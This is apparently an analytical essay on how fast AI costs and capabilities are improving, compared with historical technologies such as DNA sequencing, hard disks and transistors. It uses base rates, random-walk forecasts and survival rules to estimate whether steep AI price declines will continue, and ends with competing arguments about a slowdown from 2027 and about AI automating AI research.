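If benchmark questions leak into its training data, a small, cheap model can match an older, larger one on the test without matching it at anything else. Zhu looked for signs of leakage in the ten benchmarks that link older and newer models on his capability scale. He could test nine, and six of those behaved differently for models released in different years. Leaked questions would produce such differences, but other causes can too.

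Removing the six benchmarks barely changed the ranking of the models, but it changed the distances between them, which a price index depends on. The yearly price decline shrank from 2.4x to 1.5x under one of Zhu's three methods for handling errors in the capability scale. Under his main method, it shrank from 1.67x to 1.40x, a difference that could be due to chance. Epoch AI warns that leaked questions could also inflate the trends that follow the cheapest model.

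#### Steep early falls

Prices often fall fastest just after a capability first appears, which may explain why Epoch AI's median rate of decline rose from 50x to 200x a year when it excluded prices from before 2024. Epoch AI concluded instead that the decline had sped up. The cheapest model that could match GPT-4's science score cost $6.00 per million tokens in February 2024 and $0.13 in May, a 46-fold fall in under three months. Over the next seven months, the price fell only to $0.12. When a trend line covers so short a period, one burst of competition produces a very high annual rate.

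*The Price of Progress* shows a similar pattern across levels of performance. The cost of reaching the highest band of science scores fell by a factor of 31 a year, compared with 1.7 for the lowest band. If the cost fell faster for the highest scores because they are new, its decline should soon slow there too, whereas it should stay fast if progress has really sped up. Tracking the same scores for several more years would settle the question.

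Starting each series with the first model to reach a score also makes the starting price unusually high. This distorts the trend much as measuring the fall in sequencing costs from the $2.7 billion Human Genome Project would, though to a lesser degree, because customers did pay the first model's price.

### Algorithmic efficiency

Some of the fall in price comes from cheaper chips. Algorithmic efficiency measures only how much less computation a model needs to reach the same performance. *The Price of Progress* estimates it by dividing the fall in cost for leading open-weight models by the fall in the price of computation, which leaves about 3x a year. As with Moore's breakdown of progress in chips, the two parts add up when expressed as log rates.

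| Source of the fall in cost | Log rate, science | Log rate, mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper chips | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Better algorithms | 1.17 | 1.19 |
| Competition (closed models compared with open-weight) | 0.14 | 0.91 |
| Total | 1.67 | 2.46 |

*The Price of Progress* seems to use a slightly high estimate for chips. The estimate comes from an Epoch AI page titled *Performance per dollar improves around 30% each year*, which implies 1.30x a year, but the paper treats it as a 30% fall in cost, which is 1.43x. Correcting this raises the estimate for algorithms to about 3.5x a year. The change is small compared with the statistical uncertainty, since the 90% confidence interval for science questions runs from 1.5x to 6.8x.

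The choice of models matters more. When the same calculation includes all open-weight models, efficiency on science questions changes by 0.85x a year, a slight decline. Many developers were probably aiming for speed or abilities the test doesn't measure. The 3x figure therefore describes the most efficient models available, and the typical new model may improve much less.

These estimates concern the computation needed to run a model. Training needs separate estimates because a developer can use more computation to train a small model so that it can replace a larger one and take less computation to run. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimated that the computation needed to train a model to a given level fell by about 3x a year in a period before reasoning models. In December 2025, Epoch AI put the rate at about 6x a year, with a range of 1x to 50x. That range is too wide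 to show whether algorithms have been improving faster than before.

Some estimates are higher because they include catch-up progress, in which developers reproduce a capability that another model already has. Catching up is faster because developers know the goal is achievable and can train a small model on a larger one's answers (distillation). Price trends at a fixed score measure mostly catch-up progress, since each trend begins only once some model has reached that score. They show how quickly an existing capability gets cheaper, which can differ from how quickly new capabilities appear.

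### Time horizons

METR's time horizon measures those new capabilities by how long humans take to do the tasks that a model completes half the time. As with prices, the rate depends on the starting date. METR estimates that the time horizon has grown 17x a year since 2024, but 6.9x a year, a doubling every 131 days, since 2023. Its earlier estimate for 2019 to 2025 was 3.3x a year. In March 2026, METR corrected its method and lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. If the early values stayed the same, that would reduce the rate since 2024 from 17x to roughly 15x.

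It is hard to tell whether the trend has continued. In May 2026, METR said that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. It could say only that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours. Until METR has longer tasks, a measured plateau might reflect the limits of its tests rather than the limits of the models.

Growth in a time horizon can be expressed as an annual factor, because one task can take twice as long as another. The time horizon is comparable to the records in computing and optics, since it tracks the best performance of any model, regardless of what the model costs to run. Of those records, peak light intensity grew fastest, at 4.2x a year for 16 years. The time horizon has recently grown faster, but over a much shorter period.

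Spending per task has grown along with the time horizon. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, estimates that leading models complete tasks at the limit of their time horizon for roughly 3% of what a human would cost, and that this share hasn't risen. If human hourly pay is constant, a task that takes a person 17 times as long also costs the model's user 17 times as much. *The Price of Progress* found that the cost of running the best available model on a fixed test rose by a comparable 3x to 18x a year. The best capability has therefore become more expensive to use even as the cost of any given capability has fallen.

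Redwood Research argues that rising bills don't make AI uneconomic, because the tasks are getting longer and a human would charge more for them too. That is a fair point about whether AI can compete with human labour, but the time horizon still doesn't measure how cost changes over time, because the tasks keep changing.

### Capability indices

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from many benchmarks into one number per model. Epoch AI found that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason.

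Points can't be converted into an annual factor of improvement because the scale's zero point is arbitrary, as it is for temperatures in Celsius. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 137 in September 2024, and its o1 scored 143 that December. The second score is 4% higher, but that doesn't mean o1 is 4% better. Adding 100 to every score would reduce the 4% to less than 3% without changing the gaps between models.

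The size of a point also depends on the choice of benchmarks. Zhu's capability scale ranks models much as Epoch AI's index does, with a correlation of 0.93. The distances between models on Zhu's scale changed greatly when he removed the six suspect benchmarks. Nobody has shown that Epoch AI's index would change as much, but the similar ranking doesn't rule it out.

Individual increases in the index are also uncertain. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro took the lead from o1 in March 2025 with a score two points higher, but the two models' 90% confidence intervals overlap. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a new statistical method introduced in November 2026 gives better estimates of this uncertainty. The estimated trend of 14 points a year predates this method.

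More spending also accounts for some of the gain, since reasoning models use extra computation for each answer. *The Price of Progress* found that leading models' scores on GPQA Diamond improved about half as fast when the cost of running the test was held constant. Cost made less difference on the mathematics and software tests.

A higher index score doesn't necessarily mean that a model can do a particular job. In November 2026, Epoch AI tried six models on work from its own office. None of them, including the top two on the index, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, met the standard it expects of employees.

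### AI beside sequencing, hard disks and transistors

The cost of sequencing a genome fell fastest from October 2007, by 10x a year over the next two years and 6.3x a year over the next three. The cost of a fixed AI test fell by 5x to 12x a year over 19 months, about the same pace as sequencing in its best two years. Emberson and Roodman's figure for AI is 13x a year over roughly three years, about twice the pace of sequencing over a similar period. If Zhu's average is the better guide, AI has been improving no faster than hard disks or transistors did for decades.

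In the table, "yes" marks AI measures that hold the task constant and count the whole cost of completing it. Even these measures track the cheapest models instead of average spending, so they probably make AI progress look somewhat faster than a series like NHGRI's would.

| Measure | Period | Annual factor | Log rate | Comparable with historical costs? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNA sequencing, best two years | 2007–2009 | 10x | 2.31 | Historical cost |
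| DNA sequencing, best three years | 2007–2010 | 6.3x | 1.83 | Historical cost |
| DNA sequencing, whole series | 2001–2022 | 1.80x | 0.59 | Historical cost |
| Hard disks | 20 years | 1.79x | 0.58 | Historical cost or price |
| Transistors | 38 years | 1.65x | 0.50 | Historical cost or price |
| AI: cost of a fixed test, leading models | April 2024 – November 2025 | 4.7x to 11.7x | 1.54 to 2.46 | Yes |
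| AI: cheapest way to reach a fixed level | Since 2023 | 13x | 2.56 | Yes |
| AI: lowest price per token at a fixed score | 2021 – early 2025 | 50x (9x to 900x) | 3.91 (2.20 to 6.80) | Partly, because it ignores the number of tokens |
| AI: average list price per token at fixed capability | January 2025 – July 2026 | 1.67x (1.40x to 2.44x) | 0.51 (0.34 to 0.89) | Partly, because it ignores tokens per task and usage |
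| AI: algorithmic efficiency in running models | April 2024 – November 2025 | About 3x | About 1.1 | No, only one part of the cost |
| AI: time horizon | 2019–2025 | 3.3x | 1.19 | No, a record |
| AI: time horizon | Since 2024 | 17x | 2.84 | No, a record |
| AI: Epoch Capabilities Index | Since September 2024 | None (14 points a year) | None | No, arbitrary scale |

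## What do the base rates imply for the next few years of AI progress?

The "base rate" of very rapid progress can mean the chance that a technology picked at random improves very rapidly, which is about 3%, or the chance that one already improving very rapidly will continue to do so for several more years, which is closer to 60%. Using the 3% figure to forecast AI prices would make almost any fast decline look as if it were about to end.

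Except where a named source gives them, the probabilities below are new calculations from published figures.

### A technology picked at random

Only one of Farmer and Lafond's 66 products (1.5%), DNA sequencing, improved fast enough to count as very rapid. That share is a poor estimate of the chance that the next technology will improve very rapidly, because it is based on a single case. Without DNA sequencing the share would have been zero, and that would not have shown that very rapid progress is impossible.

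The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace found a way around this problem in the early 19th century. He imagined an urn holding white and black balls in an unknown proportion, and treated every proportion as equally likely before the first draw. If s of the first n balls are white, then

chance that the next ball is white = (s + 1) ÷ (n + 2)

This is Laplace's rule of succession, which is equivalent to adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the data. For one very rapid technology in 66, it gives 2 ÷ 68, or 2.9%. For none in 66 it gives 1.5%, and for one in the 90 technologies of the two measured collections it gives 2.2%.

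Laplace's rule probably gives too high an estimate here. It starts by assuming that the share of technologies that improve very rapidly is as likely to be 50% as 1%, and it gives the imaginary success it adds as much weight as the real one. But any sensible version of the rule gives an answer between 1% and 3%.

The base rate applies to a technology we know nothing else about, but several studies have already measured AI's falling prices. The base rate still matters if those measurements could be wrong. Suppose that 3% of technologies improve very rapidly, and that researchers always recognise them but also mistake 1% of the others for very rapid ones. Out of 10,000 technologies, they would correctly identify 300 and wrongly add 97, so a technology they called very rapid would have a 76% chance of actually being very rapid. If they mistook 10% of the others instead, the chance would be only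 24%.

For AI, the estimates of price declines that track the cheapest model are all well above 2x a year, while Zhu's average of list prices fell by only 1.67x. The low base rate is a good reason to examine that disagreement closely, but not to expect a well-measured decline to stop.

### Extending the trend in AI prices

Farmer and Lafond's random walk model can turn a past rate of progress into a probability of future progress, although they didn't apply it to AI. As a cautious starting point, suppose the cost of a fixed AI task has fallen 5x a year for three years, which is near the low end of the estimates that count the whole cost of a test. From that rate, the model can estimate the probability that the cost will at least halve each year, on average, over the next three years.

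- The past log rate is ln 5 = 1.61.
- The historical relationship between speed and volatility gives a volatility of 0.02 + 0.76 × 1.61 = 1.24.
- The median forecast is a log gain of 3 × 1.61 = 4.83, or a 125-fold fall in cost.
- The scale of the forecast error is 1.24 × √(3 + 9/3) = 3.05.
- Halving every year for three years requires a log gain of 3 × 0.693 = 2.08.
- The median is therefore z = (4.83 − 2.08) ÷ 3.05 = 0.90 error scales above the requirement.

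With three yearly changes, the forecast error follows a Student t-distribution with two degrees of freedom. For that distribution,

probability = 0.5 + z ÷ (2 × √(2 + z²))

which gives 77%. A normal distribution would give 82%. The normal is defensible because the volatility comes from other technologies and not from the three AI observations, but the wider distribution leaves some room for that borrowed value to be wrong.

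The forecast is very imprecise. It gives a 50% chance that the cost falls by between 10-fold and 1,500-fold in three years, a 25% chance that it falls by less, and a 25% chance that it falls by more. The table changes one input at a time.

| Input changed | Chance of at least 2x a year on average |
|---|---|
| None (5x a year, three yearly changes, three years ahead) | 77% |
| Past fall of 1.67x a year | 32% |
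| Past fall of 3x a year | 69% |
| Past fall of 13x a year | 82% |
| Six yearly changes instead of three | 83% |
| Shocks carry over from one year to the next (0.63) | 73% |
| Volatility of 0.62 | 89% |
| Volatility of 2.49 | 65% |
| One year ahead | 71% |
| Five years ahead | 79% |

The choice of price measure affects the probability most. On Zhu's average, AI prices have not yet fallen fast enough to pass the threshold, so anyone who thinks that measure is the right one should start at about one in three. Above 5x a year, faster price declines barely raise the probability. The fitted volatility rises almost in proportion to the log rate, so with three yearly changes the probability can't exceed 88%, however fast prices have fallen.

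Volatility is the weakest input. Growth of 5x a year is a log rate of 1.61, nearly twice the 0.84 of DNA sequencing, the fastest technology behind the historical fit. Farmer and Lafond also fitted a curve to the same data on logarithmic scales. It matches the slower technologies about as plausibly, but at 5x a year it gives a volatility of only 0.71, which raises the 77% to 87%. AI's own record is too short to show which fit is right. Even if the yearly changes were normally distributed, a volatility estimated from three of them could be from a sixth of the true value to twice it.

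Three observations are also fewer than Farmer and Lafond tested. They used at least four because the t-distribution for three has infinite variance, so there is no finite expected squared error to compare with the data.

1.24 seems too high for the AI measures that follow the cheapest model, because it implies a 13% chance that the task will cost more in three years than it does now. A series that records the lowest price so far can't rise, and anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model can keep running it. Errors in the direction of higher costs must therefore be smaller than the random walk allows.

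The last two rows of the table show another weakness in the calculation. The probability rises with the length of the forecast because bad years have more time to average out and the trend is assumed never to end. In reality, the trend is more likely to break over a longer period. The calculation also allows a very good year to make up for a flat one. If we knew the trend and volatility exactly, the chance of at least a halving would be 77% in any one year, but only 46% for it to happen in all three years.

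### How much does it matter how long the decline has lasted?

A much simpler rule ignores speed and volatility. It gives a run that has lasted t years an even chance of lasting t more, and in general

chance of lasting at least s more years = t ÷ (t + s)

This is one version of the Lindy effect, the tendency of things that have lasted longer to have longer futures. Ord (2023) derives it from Laplace's urn in *The Lindy Effect*. After n white balls in a row, the chance that the next is black is 1 ÷ (n + 2), and the median number of further white balls is about n. The chance of black falls with each white ball because the observer has more evidence that black balls are rare, even though the urn hasn't changed.

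A run of falling prices can work the same way. Suppose it has a constant but unknown chance of ending each year. Each year the run continues makes a high chance less plausible, so we should expect it to last longer, even though the run itself has not become more robust. Ord shows that a longer past can imply a longer future even if the chance of ending rises steadily with age. The effect disappears if that chance rises exponentially, as the risk of death does in old age.

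To apply the rule, we need a start date for the run. Epoch AI's price data go back to 2021, about five years ago. GPT-4, the reference point for many later comparisons, came out in March 2023, about three and a half years ago.

| Years still to come | Run began in 2021 | Run began in March 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 78% |
| 3 | 63% | 54% |
| 5 | 50% | 41% |
| 10 | 33% | 26% |

These figures are lower than the random walk's 77% partly because they give the chance that the run continues without a break, which is a stricter condition. The fairer comparison is with the 46% for three fast years in a row. The figures also apply only if the run hasn't already ended, and it may have by the measure of Zhu's index, which did not fall between January and July 2026.

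DNA sequencing shows how the rule performs over a single run. Its cost fell very rapidly from October 2007 to October 2011. After one year, the rule gave a median of one more year, but the run lasted three more. After two years, it gave two more, which was exactly right. After four, it gave four more, but the run was over. In any run, using its age to forecast the time remaining gives too low a figure in the first half and too high a figure in the second. Ord points out that this makes the forecasts balanced overall but not necessarily accurate.

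#### Plays, dogs and typical lifetimes

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott derived the same formula differently. He argued that an observer has no reason to think they have arrived at a special moment, so they are as likely to be in the first half of a run as in the second. In 1993 he used this idea to forecast the remaining runs of 44 New York plays. By 2016, according to Ord, 42 had closed, all within Gott's 95% intervals.

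Each interval ran from 1/39 of the play's age to 39 times its age, so the test was easy to pass. For an AI price decline that began in March 2023, the same method gives a range of 33 days to 137 years for the time remaining.

Caves (2008), in *Predicting future duration from present age*, objects that Gott's argument applies only to a collection of runs whose ages nobody has looked at. Half of those runs will be in the first half of their lifetimes. But once we know a particular run's age, the forecast depends on how long runs of that kind usually last. Knowing the age rules out shorter lifetimes but doesn't change the relative probabilities of longer ones. Gott's formula then follows only if lifetimes have no typical scale, meaning that the prior density for a total lifetime T is proportional to 1/T².

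To make the point, Caves collected the ages of 24 pet dogs and picked out the six that were over ten years old. For each of the six, he offered to bet Gott $1,000, at two to one in Gott's favour, that the dog would not live to twice its age. Gott declined, and Caves would have won all six bets.

Earlier runs of very rapid progress give only a little information about how long an AI price decline is likely to last. If such runs have a constant chance of ending and last 14 years on average, as the five known cases do, a run has about an 80% chance of continuing for three more years. If the average is four years, the length of the run in sequencing, the chance is 47%. The survival rule's estimate of 54% to 63% falls between the two, so it fairly reflects how little we know about the next three years.

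The rule is less suitable for long forecasts. Ord notes that it depends on the possibility that a run's chance of ending is almost zero, and a cost can't keep halving every year for a century. If every very rapid run has at least a 5% chance of ending each year, the estimated chances of a run lasting three more years fall from 63% to 54% and from 54% to 46%. The ten-year estimates fall by two-fifths, to 20% and 16%.

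### Allowing for luck in a short record

A technology attracts attention when its recent record is unusually good, and unusually good records tend to include some luck. Statisticians allow for this by shrinking their estimate of future progress, which means moving it part of the way towards the average of similar cases. They move it further when the record is shorter or noisier.

In the simplest version,

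shrunk log rate = w × AI's log rate + (1 − w) × historical average

w = S² ÷ (S² + E²)

where S is the standard deviation of log rates within the reference class and E is the standard error of AI's own rate. For three years at 5x, E is 1.24 ÷ √3, or 0.72. The table shows the result for different classes, using a normal distribution and keeping volatility at 1.24.

| Reference class | Average log rate | S | Weight on AI's record | Shrunk estimate | Chance of at least 2x a year for three years, on average |
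|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 66 products | 0.09 | 0.14 | 4% | 1.16x a year | 23% |
| The five fastest products | 0.55 | 0.18 | 6% | 1.8x a year | 46% |
| The same five, with a wider spread | 0.55 | 0.72 | 50% | 2.9x a year | 67% |
| None (no shrinkage) | – | – | 100% | 5x a year | 82% |

Shrinking the estimate towards the average of all 66 products gives the absurd forecast that a cost which has fallen 80% a year for three years will now fall only 14% a year. The calculation goes wrong because it combines the speed of a slow technology with the volatility of a very fast one. A technology with a true log rate of 0.15 would have a volatility of about 0.13, and would never produce three years of fivefold cost declines by luck.

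The second row has the same fault in a milder form. Four of its five products are computer hardware and the fifth is DNA sequencing, so it is a more sensible class for AI. But a typical member would still be very unlikely to average 5x for three years. The third row avoids this by assuming that fast technologies vary much more than those five do. No data support the exact spread of 0.72, which simply gives the AI record and the historical average equal weight.

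Equal weighting would have improved a 2011 forecast of DNA sequencing costs, but the forecast decline would still have been too fast. The log rate for the four fast years was 1.71, and the average for the four hardware products is 0.47. The midpoint gives a forecast decline of 3x a year, compared with 5.5x from the fast years alone. Over the next three years, the cost of sequencing a genome fell by 1.1x a year.

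Shrinkage has a larger effect on the chance that prices keep falling as fast as before. Without shrinkage, the chance that price declines average at least 5x a year for three more years is 50%, because the random walk's median forecast is the past trend. With equal weighting, the chance is 27%. A forecaster can therefore think that progress will probably remain very rapid and that it will probably be slower than before.

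The calculations support a starting probability of about 60% that the cost of a fixed AI task will at least halve each year, on average, for three more years. Anything from 45% to 75% is defensible. That range excludes the unshrunk 77%, which doesn't account for selection or a possible break in the trend, and the 23%, which comes from a class that can't include a technology improving this fast. For an average fivefold drop each year, about one in four is a better starting probability.

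### Prices, research efficiency and capabilities

These probabilities apply to the cost of doing something AI can already do. They are much less informative about research efficiency (how much improvement a given research effort produces) or about how quickly the best models gain new capabilities.

Prices can keep falling after the best models stop improving, because small models would still be catching up with large ones, chips would be getting cheaper, and competition could reduce margins. Models can also improve while the cost of using them rises. The length of tasks that leading models can complete has grown quickly, while the cost of each of those tasks has risen.

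Research efficiency can fall for years without slowing the decline in prices. Suppose an industry doubles its research effort every year while each researcher achieves half as much as the year before. Yearly progress and the yearly fall in cost both stay constant. If the effort then stops growing, the next year's progress halves. Moore's law depended on growing effort in roughly this way. A base rate taken from prices therefore reflects past growth in effort. We can't remove that influence using the historical cost data alone, because they don't measure effort.

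The Astral Codex Ten blog post *New Paradigms Won't Save You* makes the optimistic version of this argument. New ideas may get harder to find, but fields also attract more researchers, which has tended to keep the time between major advances roughly constant. The number of AI researchers has grown unusually fast, which supports extrapolation for as long as that growth continues, whether the new researchers are people or AI systems.

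Capabilities need a separate forecast from prices because they are usually measured by the best result so far. Researchers also still disagree about how to measure capabilities, whereas they can read prices from a price list. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) reanalyses METR's public data with new statistical models, obtains different time horizons for the same AI models, and questions how useful the measure is.

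The shape of the trend is also in dispute. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) fitted an S-curve to METR's time horizons and put its steepest point at 6 June 2025. The paper attributes the recent gains to the addition of reasoning to existing language models, which can happen only once. A curve of this kind is halfway to its ceiling at its steepest point, so the fit implies that the time horizon could at most double from its June 2025 level. At METR's doubling time of 89 days, it would have reached that ceiling by early September 2025. The paper claims only that a plateau is plausible.

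Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* applies the survival rule to capabilities instead. It dates the current era of AI from 2019, which gives the trend an even chance of lasting seven more years and a 22% chance of ending within two. These estimates depend heavily on the start date. The faster trend in Epoch AI's capabilities index began only in September 2024, and a two-year-old trend has a 50% chance of ending within two years.

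The post on new paradigms uses the same rule to estimate the wait for the next big idea. Nine years have passed since the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and 16 since modern deep learning began. The rule therefore gives a median wait of nine years for an advance about as important as the transformer, with a one-in-four chance that it arrives within about three years. For an advance about as important as deep learning, the median wait is 16 years, with a one-in-four chance of arrival within about five. These estimates can't be used to forecast prices, because prices fell steeply several times within the life of a single design.

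### "Nothing has kept this up, so it will stop"

No cost series in the historical record fell by 5x a year for more than about four years, and only DNA sequencing lasted that long. Given one such case, which did not continue, Laplace's rule still gives the next series that lasts four years a one-in-three chance of continuing. The four-year limit does not hold at the lower threshold of 2x a year, since the cost of solving mixed-integer problems fell faster than that for about 22 years.

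The argument also wrongly infers that a trend will stop soon from the fact that it will stop eventually. Astral Codex Ten gives examples of forecasters who made this mistake. The United Nations repeatedly projected that falling birth rates would level off, but they kept falling. Energy forecasters predicted year after year that the growth of solar installations would flatten, and it didn't. In early 2026, a team from Wharton fitted a curve that levels off to METR's time horizons, and the next model release soon exceeded it.

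Those examples come from a post written to collect premature predictions of a slowdown, so they can't show how common the error is. A commenter on *all exponentials are eventually s curves* notes that people can misjudge the timing just as badly in either direction. Most of the confident forecasts made for DNA sequencing in 2010 expected rapid progress to last longer than it did.

The sceptical argument is much stronger when someone can identify the limit. The airspeed record rose through three or four generations of engines and then stopped at about 3,500 kilometres an hour. Astral Codex Ten suggests that a good engineer could have calculated how fast the last type of engine could go, and a good economist could have seen that nobody would pay for the next. The argument is also stronger over long periods. If costs fell 5x a year, a task that costs $1 today would cost a hundred-thousandth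 of a cent in ten years. Electricity, or some other cost that falls slowly, would probably become the main expense before then.

### "It has kept up, so it will go on"

Farmer and Lafond's forecasts became more accurate with longer records, which gives the opposite inference some support. But most of the products they studied improved slowly, and a modest decline in cost over 30 years is much better evidence that a trend will continue than a steep decline over three.

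A trend's survival so far is also weaker evidence than it seems that the trend will continue. By the survival rule, a rapid decline that has lasted three and a half years has only even odds of lasting another three and a half. Astral Codex Ten argues that anyone who expects AI progress to stop short of some alarming level should either present a model of the process or accept the survival rule as the default. That is reasonable, but even with the 2019 start date, the default leaves a 30% chance that the trend ends within three years.

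The price of a capability may fall steeply for a few months and then barely change, as with GPT-4's science score. Meanwhile, newer models reach higher scores, and the prices of those scores start to fall steeply. A chart that always follows the latest capability can therefore show rapid decline for years, even if the price of each capability falls quickly only once. A company that already has a model good enough for its work would learn more from how prices fell two or three years after earlier capabilities appeared than from the headline rate, which comes mostly from capabilities that are still new.

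## Is AI a fair member of this reference class?

The probabilities so far treat AI as another fast-improving technology. Some critics expect AI to slow down sooner than the record suggests, because its progress relies on budgets that can't keep multiplying. Others expect it to speed up, because AI can do some of the research that improves it. It is also debatable whether AI is one technology or several, and the answer changes which past cases are fair comparisons.

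### How long can spending, staff and chips keep growing?

Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate of close to $40 billion, up from $433 million in 2023. Its spending has grown about 4x a year and OpenAI's about 3x. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that staff numbers at leading AI companies grew 2x to 3x a year from 2023 to 2025, and that the computation used to train models has grown 4x to 5x a year since 2010. By comparison, solar capacity grew 1.4x a year during the long decline in solar costs, and NHGRI's sequencing budget shrank.

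AI's speed looks less exceptional given this growth in inputs. In the figures Cunningham and colleagues use, research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both roughly tripled each year, so each doubling of effort has halved the computation needed for a given result. This is a larger gain than DNA sequencing or solar modules usually made when output doubled, but smaller than sequencing made in its fast years. The comparison is loose because research effort and production are different inputs, but it suggests that AI stands out more for how fast its inputs grow than for how much each doubling achieves.

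Anthropic's spending can't keep growing 4x a year indefinitely. At that rate, it would reach $640 billion a year in late 2028, $2.6 trillion in late 2029 and $10 trillion in late 2030, which is about a third of the present American economy.

Chip supply is also a limit. Epoch AI found that the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024, more slowly than in 2023. A company whose spending grows 4x a year is therefore taking a rising share of the world's new chips. If it started with a tenth of them, it would need all of them within five years.

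Data centres also need electricity and land. Cunningham and colleagues cite a count showing that developers cancelled at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026 after local opposition.

AI companies' revenue growth makes a funding crisis in the next year less likely, but it doesn't remove the limit on funding. The usual reply to concerns about that limit is that AI increasingly pays for itself. Benjamin Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* puts revenue growth at leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, at 3.2x in 2024, 4.7x in 2025 and an annualised 8x in early 2026. But revenue growing 8x a year would also outrun the economy within a few years, and Cunningham and colleagues note that outside investors still pay for most of the companies' spending.

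Another reply is that progress would continue without bigger budgets. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI scaling series*, a LessWrong post, combines the other sources of growth. If algorithms improve 3x a year and hardware 1.4x, the same budget buys 4.2x as much effective computation each year, or ten times as much every 1.6 years.

The weak point is the 3x figure, because researchers achieved it while their numbers were multiplying and their training runs were growing. It may not hold without that growth. Cunningham and colleagues cite a finding that algorithms for pre-training (the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text) improved 2.5x a year at the largest scale but only 1.5x at small scale. Some of the best ideas may help only in ever larger training runs.

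If inputs grew more slowly, the slowdown would show up first in the new capabilities of the best models, because prices have more room to slow and still fall quickly. The cost of a fixed test at least halves each year if its natural log falls by 0.69 or more. Cheaper chips recently contributed 0.26 to 0.36 a year to that decline, and better algorithms contributed about 1.2. Algorithmic progress could therefore slow by roughly two-thirds before the cost stopped halving each year. If it slowed by half, the cost would still fall about 2.5x a year.

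### Toby Ord's case for a slowdown from 2027

The philosopher Toby Ord, who derived the survival rule from Laplace's urn, thinks the slowdown could come well before the money runs out, based on how much improvement developers get from their computation. For years they improved models mainly by pre-training larger ones on more text. He argues that this approach has stalled, so developers have turned to reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to right answers.

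Ord (2025) concludes in *How well does RL scale?* that reinforcement learning scales "surprisingly poorly". Most of the gain comes from teaching models to make good use of longer chains of reasoning, which add to the cost of every use of the model. Developers pay for a training run only once and can spread that cost over all their customers.

His main evidence is a pair of charts that OpenAI published with its o1 model. On a mathematics competition, giving the model 100x more computation per answer raised its score from about 20% to about 80%. Using 100x more computation for reinforcement learning raised the score only from about 33% to about 66%. The second slope is about half as steep, so matching the first gain would take 10,000x more training computation.

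In *The scaling series discussion thread with Toby Ord*, Ord expected little slowdown in 2026 and "appreciable slowing in 2027+". He reasoned that developers could still increase the computation used for reinforcement learning about tenfold before it matched pre-training, and then perhaps tenfold again. On his reading of the chart, that 100x increase would produce one more gain like the step from 33% to 66%. He adds that reinforcement learning works best on tasks with answers that a computer can check, so benchmark scores may overstate progress on other tasks.

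Epoch AI replied in February 2026 that the high cost of answers is a real but temporary problem. If copying the web interface of a complex economic model cost $50,000 with the first AI able to do it, a tenfold yearly fall in cost would bring the price to $5,000 after one year and $500 after two. Epoch AI also doubts the 10,000x figure, because OpenAI removed the numbers from the horizontal axes of its charts, the slopes come from a handful of points, and a better training recipe more than doubled the slope in one later experiment.

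Epoch AI also concedes that extra thinking often improves performance more than extra reinforcement learning does on tasks a model can already do. It accepts that models below some size may never be capable agents however well developers train them, which would eventually halt the fall in prices, and that small models trained on the answers of large ones seem more brittle than their test scores suggest.

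The two sides are partly answering different questions. Ord predicts that new capabilities will arrive more slowly, while Epoch AI's strongest point is that existing ones quickly become cheaper, so both can be right. Only the objection to the slopes directly addresses his forecast, and it shows that the evidence is thin, but not that reinforcement learning scales well.

Even if he is right, progress may slow to a pace that is still fast by historical standards. *METR time horizons now 10x year* considers a case in which the faster growth in time horizons was an aberration and the older seven-month doubling returns in 2027. Two years of doubling every 3.5 months would leave horizons about ten times longer than the old trend would have, or two years ahead of it. They would then grow 3.3x a year, and among the records in computing and optics, only peak light intensity grew faster than that.

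### What if AI does the research?

The strongest reason to expect faster progress is a feedback loop. Better AI does more of the AI research, which produces better AI. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, has modelled a case in which AI takes over all AI research while the number of chips stays fixed, so further progress has to come from software, meaning algorithms, data and training methods.

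The outcome depends on a race between two effects. Each improvement in software adds research labour, because the same chips can run more or better AI researchers. But each improvement also makes the next one harder to find. In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), the time that software takes to double in efficiency changes after each doubling as follows:

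next doubling time = current doubling time × 2^(p × (1/r − 1))

Here r is the return to software research, or how many times efficiency doubles when research labour doubles. Each doubling of efficiency takes less time than the last if r is above 1, and more time if r is below 1. The other parameter, p, is smaller when researchers working in parallel get in one another's way. The model sets a ceiling on efficiency and lowers r steadily to zero as software approaches that ceiling.

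| Input | Range | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate speed-up of software progress | 2x to 32x, median 8x | Surveys of researchers, lists of possible gains, a simple economic model |
| Return to software research, r | 0.4 to 3.6, median 1.2 | Past growth in efficiency and in research effort, with adjustments |
| Room for improvement before the ceiling | A factor of 10⁶ to 10¹⁶ | Comparison with human learning, and guesswork |

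The case for an r above 1 comes from Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). It estimates that the efficiency of language models doubles about every six months, and that research effort has probably grown more slowly. If so, each doubling of effort has produced more than one doubling of efficiency.

Forethought ran its model many times with values drawn from these ranges. It estimates about a 60% chance that the loop produces at least three years of AI progress in one year, and about a 20% chance that it produces at least ten. A year of progress here means the combined gains from chips and software in a year at the recent pace. Forethought assumes that each contributed half, so software alone has to improve six times as fast as before to produce three years of progress in one.

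In a single run with middling values, most of the acceleration comes from the initial eightfold speed-up. Forethought takes the recent doubling time for software as three months, which the speed-up cuts to 11 days. With r starting at 1.2, room for 33 doublings and p set at 0.3 for illustration, the doubling time then shrinks by only 11% before the ceiling starts to lengthen it again. Software doubles about 22 times in the first year, which is equivalent to a little under three years of ordinary AI progress.

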